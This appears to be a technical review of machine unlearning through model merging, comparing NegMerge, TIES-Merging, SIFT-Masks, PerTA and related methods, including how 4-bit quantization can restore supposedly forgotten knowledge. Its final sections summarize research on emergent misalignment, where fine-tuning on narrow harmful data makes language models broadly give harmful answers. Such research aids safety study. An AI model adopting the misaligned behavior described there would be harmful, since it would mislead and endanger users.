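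Both methods failed on Tiny ImageNet. The retrained model classifies 99.98% of the retain set and 63.60% of the forget set correctly. After NegMerge, the model classified 75.95% and 71.87% correctly, so it lost about 24 points of accuracy on the retain set and still recognized too much of the forget set. The attempt to forget half of CIFAR-10 also fell well short, with a membership score of 6.3% against a target of 19.3%.

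### Later tests by other researchers

Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) tested NegMerge independently in *Unmerge*. They trained ResNet-50, a larger network, on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet, then tried to make it forget groups of classes such as trees or cats and dogs. Their score is the product of three factors, one each for the forget, retain and test images. Each factor is 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the resulting model and a retrained one, so a perfect match scores 1.

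For a network that started from ImageNet weights, NegMerge averaged 0.860 over three groups of CIFAR-100 classes, and subtracting a single update averaged 0.858. The mask helped more on Tiny ImageNet, where it scored 0.816 against 0.789 for cats and dogs and 0.789 against 0.752 for insects and similar animals. For aquatic mammals, the mask did slightly worse than the single update. Tang and colleagues also repeated the tree test with three random seeds and got 0.901 with the mask and 0.895 without it, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds.

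These results probably understate what the mask can do, because Tang and colleagues merged only three models, each trained at a different learning rate. With three models, a quarter of the weights that move at random would pass the mask by chance. Kim and colleagues also found that a merge of five CLIP models forgot noticeably less than a merge of ten.

The larger problem is damage to the retain set, and more models would not fix it. On CIFAR-100, NegMerge left the network with 73.5% test accuracy, against 80.5% for the retrained model. Kim and colleagues had the same problem with 27 models when they made ResNet-18 forget one whole CIFAR-10 class. Test accuracy ended at 81.8%, against 92.5% for the retrained model. Fine-tuning on pictures of trees strengthens features that the network also uses for other plants, and the mask is computed without the retain set, so it lets those changes through.

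Tang and colleagues' own method, Unmerge, does use the retain set. It runs the forget and retain images through the network and records each layer's inputs. In each layer, it then finds a few directions that the forget images use and subtracts the part of the weight update that responds to them. A penalty shrinks the subtraction wherever the retain images use the same directions. The best version scored 0.985 on the three CIFAR-100 groups and took 8 seconds, compared with 0.860 and 11 seconds for NegMerge. Removing the penalty from this version lowered its score on trees from 0.987 to 0.817, even after retuning the strength of the subtraction. However, Unmerge needs the retain images, while NegMerge was designed to train without them.

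Neither approach solves the problem of forgetting random CIFAR-10 images. When Tang and colleagues tried to make a model forget random subsets of the tree images, Unmerge barely changed it, because random images share no direction that the others lack. SalUn and a related relabeling method did change the model, but a membership attack could then identify the forgotten images with 84–88% accuracy, compared with 63–68% for a retrained model. No method that Tang and colleagues tried reproduced the retrained model.

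Lin and colleagues found that when CLIP unlearns one ImageNet class after another, its accuracy on the classes it forgot first partly recovers, which they attribute to later updates canceling earlier ones. With their magnitude vote across requests, accuracy on the forgotten classes stayed near zero throughout the sequence on both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. They don't name NegMerge among their seven baselines, but the two rules could be combined, with a consensus mask over several models for each request and a magnitude vote across requests.

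## Sign-based merging and unlearning in language models

No one appears to have published a test of the sign-consensus mask on a language model. Kim and colleagues tested it only on image models. Tang and colleagues used it as a baseline for image classifiers, and their preliminary study of a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, extends their own method, Unmerge. Other researchers have used signs or merging to make language models forget, and their results show which problems the mask would face.

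Forgetting can mean suppressing an output, so that the model stops giving a certain answer, or removing the influence of data, so that the model behaves as though it had never trained on them. A model that never trained on the data may still give some right answers. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with BBC news articles. A model trained on the articles scored 0.644 on questions about them, and a model that had never seen them scored 0.328. Subtracting a weight update from the first model lowered its score to 0.011, which suppresses the answers thoroughly but lowers the score more than removing the articles' influence would.

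### Merging a model that forgot too much with one that forgot too little

SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, held a contest in 2025 on removing sensitive content from language models. Every team started from OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights that had already been trained on invented stories, invented biographies with phone numbers and email addresses, and real documents. The teams had to make the model forget some of these texts and keep the rest. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, entered a TIES merge of two models and came second of 26 teams.

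They trained two LoRA adapters with the same objective but different settings:

L_total = α L_npo + β L_gdr + γ L_klr

The first term, negative preference optimization (NPO), lowers the probability of the forget-set texts by treating them as answers to avoid. The second is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The third penalizes the model when its predictions on the retain set differ from those of the original model. The coefficients α, β and γ balance the three terms.

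The contest's overall score is the average of a task aggregate, an MMLU score and a membership score. The task aggregate measures whether the model has lost the forget set and kept the retain set, both when it continues a text and when it answers questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The membership score is based on the AUC of a membership-inference attack, which is the chance that the attack rates a random forget-set text as more familiar than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5, equivalent to guessing, gives a score of 1, while an AUC of 0 or 1 gives a score of 0.

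| | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, team's own test | 0.968 | 0.045 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Second model, team's own test | 0.659 | 0.364 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| TIES merge, team's own test | 0.939 | 0.997 | 0.480 | 0.806 |
| TIES merge, official test | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| Winning team, official test | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |

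The first model forgot too much. Its AUC was 0.022 because it gave forget-set texts far lower probability than texts outside its training data, which makes them as easy to identify as high probability would. The second model forgot too little, with an AUC of 0.818. The merged model had an AUC of 0.501.

The merge did not keep that balance on the organizers' data, where its membership score was only 0.048. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two data sets differed. Either too much or too little forgetting could produce a score this low, but the high task aggregate points to too much. The official result looks much like that of the first model alone, so the contest gives little evidence that merging helped.

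On the team's own data, TIES-Merging scored 0.806 overall, much better than the other merging rules. A linear merge scored 0.244, below both source models, and the best alternative, which drops changes at random before a TIES merge, scored 0.561. The membership score makes up a third of the total and depends on hitting an AUC of 0.5, so it could account for TIES-Merging's whole lead over that alternative. The team also tried keeping 60%, 80% and 100% of each update and got the best result with 80%, far more than the usual 20%. Because they chose that setting by its score on the same data, 0.806 is probably too optimistic.

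Xu and colleagues attribute the election's success to its preference for larger changes. With only two models, the larger change is not necessarily the one that balances forgetting. They did not test trimming and averaging without the election, so the comparison can't isolate what the signs contributed.

They also followed the first model's weights during training. Its scores on the forget and retain sets fell together until step 165, about 0.8 of a pass through the data, after which its knowledge of the retain set recovered. The weight changes before and after step 165 formed an angle of roughly 70 to 85 degrees, so the later phase moved the weights in a largely new direction instead of undoing the earlier change. The early change was also nearly at right angles to the total change, so the later phase must have moved the weights much further.

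The merged model had failures that barely showed in its benchmark scores. When asked for the email address of a person in the forget set, it answered with a string of sixes, and it gave the same answer when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Xu and colleagues asked the model 50 such common-knowledge questions, and its score fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35 afterward. They attribute the failures to the training, which keeps pushing the model away from certain answers without showing it a better one. Repeating a digit is an easy way to avoid those answers, especially as the biographies are full of numbers. The MMLU score hardly changed, perhaps because the test only requires choosing among given options.

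Xu and colleagues base their criticism of the metrics on these failures. The model answered in sixes even though its AUC was almost exactly 0.5, and the original OLMo model scored 0.46 in their test, where the organizers' ideal is 0.5. ROUGE counts shared wording, so a long answer in different words could leak an email address and still pass. They also cite recent studies that criticize unlearning benchmarks for encouraging models to overfit the training set, which creates an illusion of forgetting. Their own system suppresses answers, and its results do not show that the data's influence is gone.

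### Fixing the signs before training

In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) go beyond suppression and seek a model identical to the one the same procedure would have produced without the data. In their setting, many users each contribute a small data set and may later ask for its removal. The developer fine-tunes the base model separately on each user's data, adds the updates together, and keeps only the total. To remove a user's data, the developer repeats that user's fine-tuning run and subtracts the resulting update from the total.

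This works for a plain sum but not for a TIES merge, because removing one model can change the vote. At weight B in the six-weight example, the changes are +0.6, −0.9 and +0.4, and TIES-Merging moves the weight by +0.5. Without Model 1, the vote turns negative and the merged change becomes −0.9. To redo the vote, the developer would have to retrain every remaining model.

SIFT-Masks chooses signs at random instead of by vote. Before any training, it draws a random sign for every weight, and all models share these signs. If weight B gets a plus sign, fine-tuning may increase B or leave it unchanged. After each training step, SIFT-Masks resets any change in the wrong direction to zero. Suppose three models change B by +0.6, 0 and +0.4. The total is +1.0, and subtracting Model 1's +0.6 leaves +0.4, exactly what the other two would have produced by themselves.

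At each weight, every model's change is either zero or has the shared random sign. Each user gets a mask marking the weights their model changed, and the program applies the summed changes only at those weights when it serves that user. A mask depends only on the random signs and that user's data, so it stays valid when other users leave. EMR-Merging builds its masks by comparing each update with the merged one, so it would have to rebuild them after every removal.

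Kuo and colleagues tested SIFT-Masks on models with 0.7 to 1.5 billion weights. One test used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, with one model fine-tuned per author. The average probability of the right answer was 0.94 with SIFT-Masks, 0.09 with a plain merge, and 0.31 with masks that select weights by closeness to the summed change. In another test, they merged 2,500 LoRA adapters, one per Reddit user, and the merged model had to name the forum each comment came from.

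| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each user | 0.86 | 95 GB |
| One adapter trained on all users | 0.74 | 38 MB |
| Plain merge | 0.59 | 38 MB |
| EMR-Merging | 0.72 | 3.01 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 0.82 | 3.01 GB |

The masks produce this accuracy, and the shared signs do not help without them. On TOFU, the sign-fixed models merged without masks gave the right answer a probability of 0.09, the same as the plain merge, although they had no sign conflicts. Kuo and colleagues explain that the merged model still contains changes at weights that a given user's model did not change, often because the shared sign was wrong for that user. This agrees with the earlier CLIP experiment, in which models lost accuracy even when no two tasks changed the same weight. In a smaller comparison, TIES-Merging beat the plain merge with four or five tasks but fell behind as the number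 of tasks grew.

Before merging, models trained with randomly fixed signs lose little accuracy. On Reddit and on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, they did about as well as ordinary fine-tuned models, though they learned slightly more slowly. A network evidently has many ways to learn a task, even when it can use only half of the possible directions. The signs contain no information about the data, because the program drew them before reading any of it.

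Removing one of 500 users takes 20 training steps with SIFT-Masks. With the masks from earlier methods it takes 9,980, because all 499 remaining models need retraining. Kuo and colleagues also report a 250-fold saving over a single model trained on everyone's data. That figure counts how many users' data need retraining as all 500 users leave one after another, which is about 125,000 for the single model and 499 for SIFT-Masks. The single model took up to 800 training steps, so SIFT-Masks reduces the steps for one removal by a factor of at most 40. However, it requires storing the masks, and 500 of them need as much space as 16 full models.

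Exact removal also requires the developer to keep each user's data until that user asks for deletion, and the repeated training run must reproduce the original weights, which requires the same random seeds, software and hardware. The method covers only the fine-tuning data, so anything the base model learned in pre-training stays. Kuo and colleagues class NegMerge as an approximate method without a guarantee, which is fair because its update only estimates what the model learned from the forget set.

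### Weighting each change by its importance

In language models, subtracting an update often damages knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Cai and colleagues looked at the 30 weights that such a subtraction would raise the most in one test. For most of them, the change pointed in the direction that increases the error on the retain set. Their method, PerTA, therefore scales every entry of the update separately:

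θ_new = θ_full − W ⊙ τ_forget

Here θ_full is the model after fine-tuning on all the data, and τ_forget is the update from a copy of the base model fine-tuned on the forget set alone. Each entry of W lies between 0 and 1:

W = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

Here g_f and g_r are the gradients of the error on the forget set and the retain set at that weight. If they are 3 and 1, the method subtracts 75% of the change, and if they are 1 and 3, it subtracts 25%. A second version squares the gradients, which changes these shares to 90% and 10%. Both versions need only one update, while the consensus mask needs several, but they also need the retain set, which the mask does not use.

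Cai and colleagues tested PerTA on TOFU by removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word after seeing its beginning. They also measured forget quality, a statistical comparison of each model's answers with those of a model trained without the forget set, where 0 is a perfect match. The table averages the three tasks for a model with 1 billion weights. Utility combines performance on the retain set with general knowledge.

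| | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | −11.8 | 0.599 |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0 | 0.596 |
| NPO plus retain-set training | 0.122 | 0.316 | −3.5 | 0.493 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.059 | 0.207 | −6.2 | 0.495 |
| PerTA | 0.072 | 0.376 | −0.7 | 0.556 |
| PerTA with squared gradients | 0.080 | 0.414 | −0.9 | 0.562 |

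PerTA preserved nearly twice as much of the retain set as plain subtraction did, and came much closer to the retrained model in forget quality. It still lost about half of the retain-set memory. When forgetting 10% of the data, it took 7 minutes, compared with 23 for NPO with retain-set training.

Much of the improvement comes from subtracting less of the update. Cai and colleagues also tried multiplying the update by 0.5 at every weight. On the 10% task this raised retain-set extraction from 0.114 to 0.309, more than PerTA's 0.266, with slightly higher utility. PerTA had better forget quality, at −1.1 against −2.8. The per-weight factors therefore seem to make the forgetting more like that of a retrained model, while a well-chosen λ protects the retain set just as well.

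The formula also ignores the direction of the retain-set gradient. Subtracting a change can raise the error on retained data at one weight and lower it at another, but PerTA shrinks both changes alike if the gradients are equally large. If the entries of W also depended on the gradient's sign, they could leave the second change at full strength, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

PerTA aims to remove the influence of the forgotten data by approximating a model trained only on the retain set. Cai and colleagues therefore accept false answers about forgotten people, since a model that never learned the facts may also invent them. For developers who want the model to decline such questions, they suggest adding an update obtained by training it to answer "I don't know", which would be a form of suppression.

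Developers can also protect the retain set after any unlearning method has finished. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, run a small sample of retain-set text through the model and find the main directions in each layer's inputs. They shrink the part of the final update that responds to those directions, then enlarge the rest until the model forgets as much as before. In their main TOFU comparison, SAGE increased retained ability by an average of 26.3% across six methods that unlearn by training. They discuss NegMerge only as related work, but SAGE would be a natural addition to it because NegMerge's consensus mask does nothing to protect the retain set.

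### Merging one adapter per request

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, handle deletion requests that arrive one after another. Their models answer questions about images and text, and the data are 1,000 invented medical reports and labor contracts. For each request, they train a LoRA adapter from the same base model to fail on the forget set and perform normally on the retain set. They then merge all the adapters trained so far, which avoids repeatedly editing the same model.

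The MCU method works on directions that span many weights instead of on single weights. It breaks each adapter's update into a few main directions, drops the weak ones and limits entries that are far larger than the rest. It then compares directions from different requests, since adding them strengthens those that point the same way and partly cancels those that point in opposite ways. MCU adjusts the directions as little as possible so that none oppose each other, then adds up the updates. This resembles resolving sign conflicts, but it can find conflicts that a comparison of single weights misses.

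The table gives accuracy on questions about images after 50 requests, in percent. Forget-set accuracy should be low and retain-set accuracy high.

| | Qwen2-VL-7B, forget | Qwen2-VL-7B, retain | LLaVA-1.5-7B, forget | LLaVA-1.5-7B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.0 | 88.6 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.8 | 76.5 | 45.6 | 35.2 |
| TIES-Merging | 39.5 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 36.9 |
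| MCU | 31.4 | 85.4 | 25.3 | 67.4 |

TIES-Merging beat task arithmetic by about 2 to 3 points in every column, so sign election helped a little. But on LLaVA, both methods left the model better at the questions it should have forgotten than at those it should have retained. The magnitude vote worked much better for Lin and colleagues, who kept CLIP's accuracy on forgotten classes near zero. Their task differs in important ways, since they negated ordinary fine-tuning updates and made CLIP forget broad image classes rather than details about individual people.

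Wang, Zhang and colleagues also merged the adapters for 20 requests, leaving one out each time. The merged model still partly forgot the people in the omitted request, though none of the merged adapters had been trained to forget them. They call this useful transfer between requests. It suggests that the adapters teach the model a general tendency to fail on this kind of record, because an adapter trained on other people's records can't single out what the model knows about the people in the omitted request. High accuracy on the retain set shows that the tendency is limited. The main experiments measure wrong answers and don't include a retrained model for comparison, so they show suppression, though the paper describes its aim as removing information.

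### Rounding the weights can restore forgotten knowledge

Developers often store a language model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller hardware. This is called quantization, and it rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. The gap between allowed values in a block of weights is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest magnitude in the block. If that magnitude is 0.8, the allowed values are 0.1 apart at 4 bits and about 0.006 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.32 to 0.31. At 4 bits, both values become 0.3, and the edit to that weight disappears. A change of 0.01 alters the rounded value of only about one weight in ten.

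Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured how quantization affects models that have unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with methods that also protect the retain set kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After rounding to 4 bits, they kept 83%. In one case the share rose from 13% to 89%.

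They attribute this to small updates. Popular unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while ordinary training of language models often uses rates more than ten times higher. The penalty for harming the retain set also keeps the changes small. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. The edit hid the knowledge but did not remove it from the weights. Larger updates to selected parts of the network reduced the problem, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the results very sensitive to the settings.

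Confining the changes to a LoRA adapter also seems to help unlearning survive quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) trained one adapter to forget, merged it into the base model and quantized the result to 4 bits. This preserved forgetting substantially better than updating all the weights did.

Cai and colleagues tested PerTA with rounding but did not state the number of bits. Extraction strength rose from 0.072 to 0.095 on the forget set and from 0.376 to 0.421 on the retain set. Both figures moved toward those of the model before unlearning, as expected if rounding erased part of the edit, but most of the forgetting remained. Forget quality fell more, from −0.7 to −1.3.

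PerTA subtracts a single update, so this test doesn't show how rounding would affect a merge of several models. There seems to be no published rounding test of forgetting by merging. Xu and colleagues don't report one for their TIES merge, and the main MCU experiments don't include one. Kuo and colleagues' exact method doesn't need such a test for the removed fine-tuning data, because rounding can't restore data that had no part in producing the weights.

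It is hard to predict whether unlearning with the sign-consensus mask would survive rounding to 4 bits. Masking leaves fewer weights to change, so the developer may need a larger λ, and larger changes are more likely to survive rounding. But the mask ignores magnitude, so many of the changes it keeps may be too small to matter at 4 bits. A first test could be to round one of the unlearned CLIP models and measure its accuracy on the forget set again, which would take little compute.

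## Do agreeing signs show what the data taught?

The sign-consensus mask relies on Kim and colleagues' conjecture that if a weight changes in the same direction in all models trained on the same forget set under different settings, the forget set caused the change.

A doctor tracing food poisoning reasons similarly. If thirty guests ate different main courses but the same salad, and all fell ill, the doctor suspects the salad. But if all thirty also drank the same water, the doctor can't tell whether the salad or the water made them ill.

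The forget set caused a change if the same training on other data would not have produced it. When 30 copies of CLIP train on photographs of cars and all lower the same weight, the cause could be the cars, the task of classifying photographs, or further training of any kind. Subtracting a change specific to cars makes CLIP worse at recognizing cars, but subtracting one that any photograph classification task would produce also makes it worse at ImageNet, which the developer wants to preserve.

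The comparison between agreeing and conflicting weights doesn't separate these cases. The agreeing weights produced more forgetting, but they would also do so if they only contained less random variation. Some of what the models agree on is clearly specific to cars, since subtracting it reduced accuracy on cars far more than on ImageNet, but how much is unknown.

### What else the models have in common

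The 30 CLIP models were trained almost identically except for the random alterations to their training images. They started from the same base and used the same optimizer (AdamW), learning rate and weight decay, and the Cars models all made 70 passes through the data. Every model also saw at least one alteration per image, so all 30 had to learn to handle distorted photographs.

In every model, weight decay lowers positive weights and raises negative ones by a tiny fraction of their value at each training step. Its strength ranged from 0.00001 to 0.0001 across the 27 small classifiers, but it pulled a given weight in the same direction in all of them.

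There seems to be no published measurement of how much agreement weight decay causes, but the CLIP settings allow a rough estimate. The Cars training set has 8,144 photographs, so 70 passes in batches of 128 take about 4,500 steps. The learning rate starts at 0.00001 and averages half of that, and weight decay is 0.1, so decay shrinks each weight by about 0.2% in total, or roughly 0.00004 for a weight of 0.02. The optimizer's other updates change a weight by about the learning rate at each step. Even if their directions were random, they would add up to about 0.0004, ten times the change from weight decay.

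By this estimate, a weight would have to be about 0.4 for decay alone to make all 30 models agree half the time, and most of CLIP's weights are far smaller. Decay therefore probably explains little of the agreement in CLIP's large matrices. It could explain more in the short vectors whose entries are near 1, unless the developer exempts them from decay. A developer can check this without more training by counting how many of the agreeing changes point toward zero. A share well above half would suggest decay.

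The shared base can also make signs agree. On each image, training changes the weight from unit i to unit j in proportion to the activity of i multiplied by an error signal at j. Some units in a trained network are active for almost every image. For weights from these units to j, the sign of the change depends only on whether a higher or lower output from j would reduce the error. One adjustment to j can therefore set many signs at once, and models from the same base will agree on all of them if they need the same adjustment.

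For each layer of a ResNet-50, Tang and colleagues measured how much of the main directions used by the images to forget, which were pictures of trees, lies within those used by the images to keep, where 1 means all of it. The overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block, so changes in early layers mostly run along directions that all kinds of images use. This fits the finding that the CLIP models agree more in deep layers, where the overlap is lower, and counts in favor of inferring what the data taught from agreeing signs.

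But in Tang and colleagues' experiments, which merged three models, the mask removed little of the shared part. They also measured the distance between the network's internal representations of trees and those of other images, and compared it with the same distance in a retrained network. The relative gap was 0.674 after subtracting a single update and 0.667 after subtracting the masked merge.

The models in a pool also learn the same type of task with the same output format. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with a vector for each class name. Kim and colleagues froze the layer that holds the class vectors, so training can only move image vectors closer to the right class vectors. Fine-tuning on textures and fine-tuning on traffic signs both require this kind of adjustment.

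*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) split the updates from a scene data set and two collections of everyday objects into a component shared by all three and a remainder for each. Adding the shared component to the base model raised accuracy on ImageNet by over 0.5%, although none of the updates came from ImageNet. The remainders had little effect, and only one of the three original updates helped. Similarly, the component shared by two digit data sets improved accuracy on traffic signs more than either digit update did. These gains are small, but a mask over models trained on cars would probably keep changes of this kind, and subtracting them would make the model slightly worse at recognizing images in general.

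Some of the change in the weights may also come from further training of any kind. Pre-training usually stops before every weight has settled, and fine-tuning brings a new loss, learning rate and batch size, so the weights can move even if the fine-tuning data contain nothing new.

### Do updates for different data sets look alike?

If shared causes produced most of the agreement, models fine-tuned on different data sets from the same base would have similar updates. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated updates and −1 for opposite ones.

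*DivMerge* (2025), a paper on merging language models, describes similarities close to zero as typical for different tasks, which supports the inference. If shared causes explained all the agreement in the Cars pool, nearly a fifth of the changed weights would move the same way on any data set. Two updates would then have a similarity of at least about 0.2, even if the other four-fifths of the weights were unrelated. Similarities near zero are compatible with some shared drift, but not with a mask that consists mostly of it. The argument is limited because it applies a finding from language models to CLIP.

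Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) found that many unrelated tasks looked similar by cosine similarity. It attributes this to the measure, which ignores the size of a change and the model's confidence, but a drift common to all fine-tuning would produce the same pattern. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the updates for 20 CLIP tasks are all about equally aligned with their average. A common component could explain this, but some alignment is expected without one because each update makes up a twentieth of the average. Twenty completely unrelated updates of equal size would each have a cosine similarity of 0.22 with their average.

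*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning rather than the weights. For six models and eight tasks, it measured how fine-tuning shifted the match between images and text prompts. The average similarity between these shifts was 0.473 for different models fine-tuned on the same task and 0.227 for one model fine-tuned on different tasks. A task therefore has a recognizable effect even when the base model changes. The 0.227 average also suggests that different tasks share some effect, though that similarity varied widely between pairs.

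Yadav and colleagues found a similar overlap in the eleven models they adapted with (IA)³, each for a different language task. Parameters on which these models disagreed in sign tended to have smaller changes, so they suggested that high agreement goes with parameters that are influential overall. Because the models trained on different data sets, no single data set can have caused their agreement. Agreement here picks out parameters that matter to many tasks, whereas Kim and colleagues use it to find parameters that matter to one data set.

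### Keeping the changes that agree with a gradient

Sign agreement is also useful when a developer replaces a base model. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned model A for a task and then wants to move to B, a newer base with the same architecture but different pre-training. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, transfer A's update τ_A to B by filtering it with a few labeled examples of the task. They compute the gradient g of B's error on these examples and keep the change at weight i only if

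sign(τ_A,i) = sign(−g_i)

Because −g points in the direction that reduces the error, every change that passes the filter reduces B's error on the task if the step is small enough. With several examples, the filter uses the majority sign among them.

Rinaldi and colleagues prove that the vote becomes reliable as the number of examples N grows. If a single example gives the right sign with probability p above 1/2, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²). With ten examples, this guarantees 96% when p = 0.9 but only 18% when p = 0.6, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. For small N, the evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

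The main experiments transfer updates between two CLIP models with different pre-training. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over five image data sets, with one labeled image per class.

| Change to model B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.5 |
| A's update, unmasked | 54.8 |
| A's update, random mask | 54.5 |
| Random update, gradient-sign mask | 54.8 |
| One training step on the same images | 59.9 |
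| A's update, gradient-sign mask | 64.5 |
| A's update, all signs set to match −g | 64.2 |
| A's update, mask from the signs of B's own fine-tuning | 85.7 |
| A's update, all signs set to match B's own fine-tuning | 92.9 |
| Full fine-tuning of B | 94.7 |

The random mask had no effect, so the ten-point gain doesn't come just from making a smaller edit. The NegMerge experiments lack this control. On language tasks, the method also raised the average accuracy of a T5 model from 43.5% to 58.5% with 50 examples per class, while the unmasked update lowered it to 42.1%.

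The random update also failed, which suggests that A's update contributes something the gradient signs don't. That control may be too weak, because the random numbers match only the overall mean and spread of A's update. Real fine-tuning changes some layers much more than others, so shuffling A's changes within each layer would be a fairer test.

The useful signs come from the gradient. When Rinaldi and colleagues replaced all of A's signs with those of −g, accuracy was almost the same as when they kept only the matching changes (64.2% against 64.5%), so A's update contributes mainly the sizes of the changes. This makes sense because A and B were pre-trained separately, so a given weight need not play the same role in both, and many of the matches are probably coincidences. The result shows that a few examples of a task contain useful information about signs for one particular base, but not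 that two models agree on a sign because they learned the same thing.

It also doesn't show that these signs are specific to one data set. In another experiment, Rinaldi and colleagues merged the five updates with TIES-Merging and filtered the result with a single mask based on the most common gradient sign across the five tasks. With two images per class, the merged model averaged 66.0% accuracy, against 65.9% for five separate models that each used their own task's update and mask. If five tasks can share one set of signs without losing accuracy, much of the gain may come from changes that help with image classification in general. Masking with a gradient from an unrelated data set would test this directly.

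Rinaldi and colleagues conclude that directions transfer between base models but magnitudes don't. They tried a mask that multiplies each of A's changes by the matching change from B's own fine-tuning, then maps large products to 1 and small ones to nearly 0. It scored only 55.3%. But their training settings let a weight move by only about 0.01, so the products are at most about 0.0001 and the mask shrinks the whole update to almost nothing. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether magnitudes transfer.

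### Ten models of the same task

If training data determined the signs, models trained on the same data should agree much more than models trained on different data. Yadav and colleagues provide evidence against this. They downloaded ten public fine-tuned copies of BERT, a small language model, for each of three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and what a pronoun refers to (WNLI).

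When Yadav and colleagues compared models trained on the same task, the share of weights with a sign conflict grew as they trimmed less, and it reached almost 80% when they kept nearly all the changes. The share was about as high as in their comparison of models trained on different tasks. They suspect that these networks have many more weights than they need, so many different subsets of the weights could solve the same task, and separate training runs would move the same weight in different directions.

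Ten models with random signs would agree at only 0.2% of weights. The BERT models agreed at about 20%, a hundred times as many. That is not far below the 29% of changed weights that survived with ten CLIP models.

Some of that 20% may have nothing to do with the data, though. BERT stores a vector for each of about 30,000 words and word pieces, and these vectors make up about a fifth of its weights. A task with a few thousand sentences uses only some of these words. The vectors for the others get no training signal, so in every model they either stay where they are or shrink under weight decay, and they never conflict.

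Same-task and different-task conflicts are also hard to compare directly. The different-task figures appear to come from the (IA)³ experiment, which trained a few scaling vectors in a different model. The ten BERT models came from different developers who may have used very different settings, so their conflicts don't show how often signs would conflict between models trained the same way.

The ten models have more in common than their sign conflicts suggest. On RTE, averaging the weights scored 59.9%, while adding up the updates and tuning λ scored 71.8%. The two merged updates differ only in size, so the changes that survive cancellation contain what the task requires, but averaging makes them too small. TIES-Merging scored 72.2%, so removing the conflicts added little. MRPC shows the same pattern, with 78.2% for the average, 86.0% for the tuned sum and 86.8% for TIES-Merging. The shared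 changes are therefore useful for the task, but they might also appear after training on other data.

### Similar behavior from different data

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that the weight updates from different harmful data sets have high cosine similarity. Linearly interpolating between the weights of two such models also produced harmful models.

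A consensus mask over several models trained on bad medical advice would therefore probably keep many changes that training on bad financial advice also causes. This suits a developer who wants to remove the harmful behavior, but not one who wants to remove the influence of the medical data.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, provides some of the most direct measurements of general drift, using a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf took the Adam optimizer's first step on a given data set, which depends only on the sign of the gradient at each weight, and calculated how far it would shift the model toward misaligned answers and away from aligned ones.

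Every update from real text pointed slightly toward misaligned answers. The update from ordinary harmless chat had a cosine similarity of 0.0233 with the direction of misalignment, higher than the 0.0192 for insecure code. The similarity was 0.0316 for insecure code with scrambled links between questions and answers, and 0.000003 for a random direction. Nadaf doesn't identify what these data sets have in common, but the common part is large. When the same insecure code was given an educational purpose, the two versions' effects differed by only about 7% of the effect they shared.

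A similar test after full training gave a similar result. One model trained on harmful examples from four domains, and another trained on the same amount of equally varied harmless text. The log-probability of misaligned answers rose by 128.2 in the first model and 115.2 in the second, so nearly 90% of the rise also occurred with harmless data. Yet a judge model rated 26.9% of the first model's answers as misaligned, compared with 1.0% of the second's. The small part of the rise specific to harmful data seems to account for nearly all the difference in behavior. A mask that keeps whatever changes consistently could therefore keep mostly changes that harmless data also produces.

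Some of Nadaf's comparisons control for general drift. For three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, Nadaf first removed the part of the change in their internal signals that all three had in common. The remaining changes still had a sharing score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size, so the three models have something in common beyond general drift.

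Fine-tuned models can behave alike after very different changes. Researchers found a single direction in the activations of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that separates misaligned from aligned answers. They extracted it from a model trained on bad medical advice, and removing it from another model trained on extreme sports advice cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. They also trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the activations. This adapter alone made the model broadly misaligned, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the first direction.

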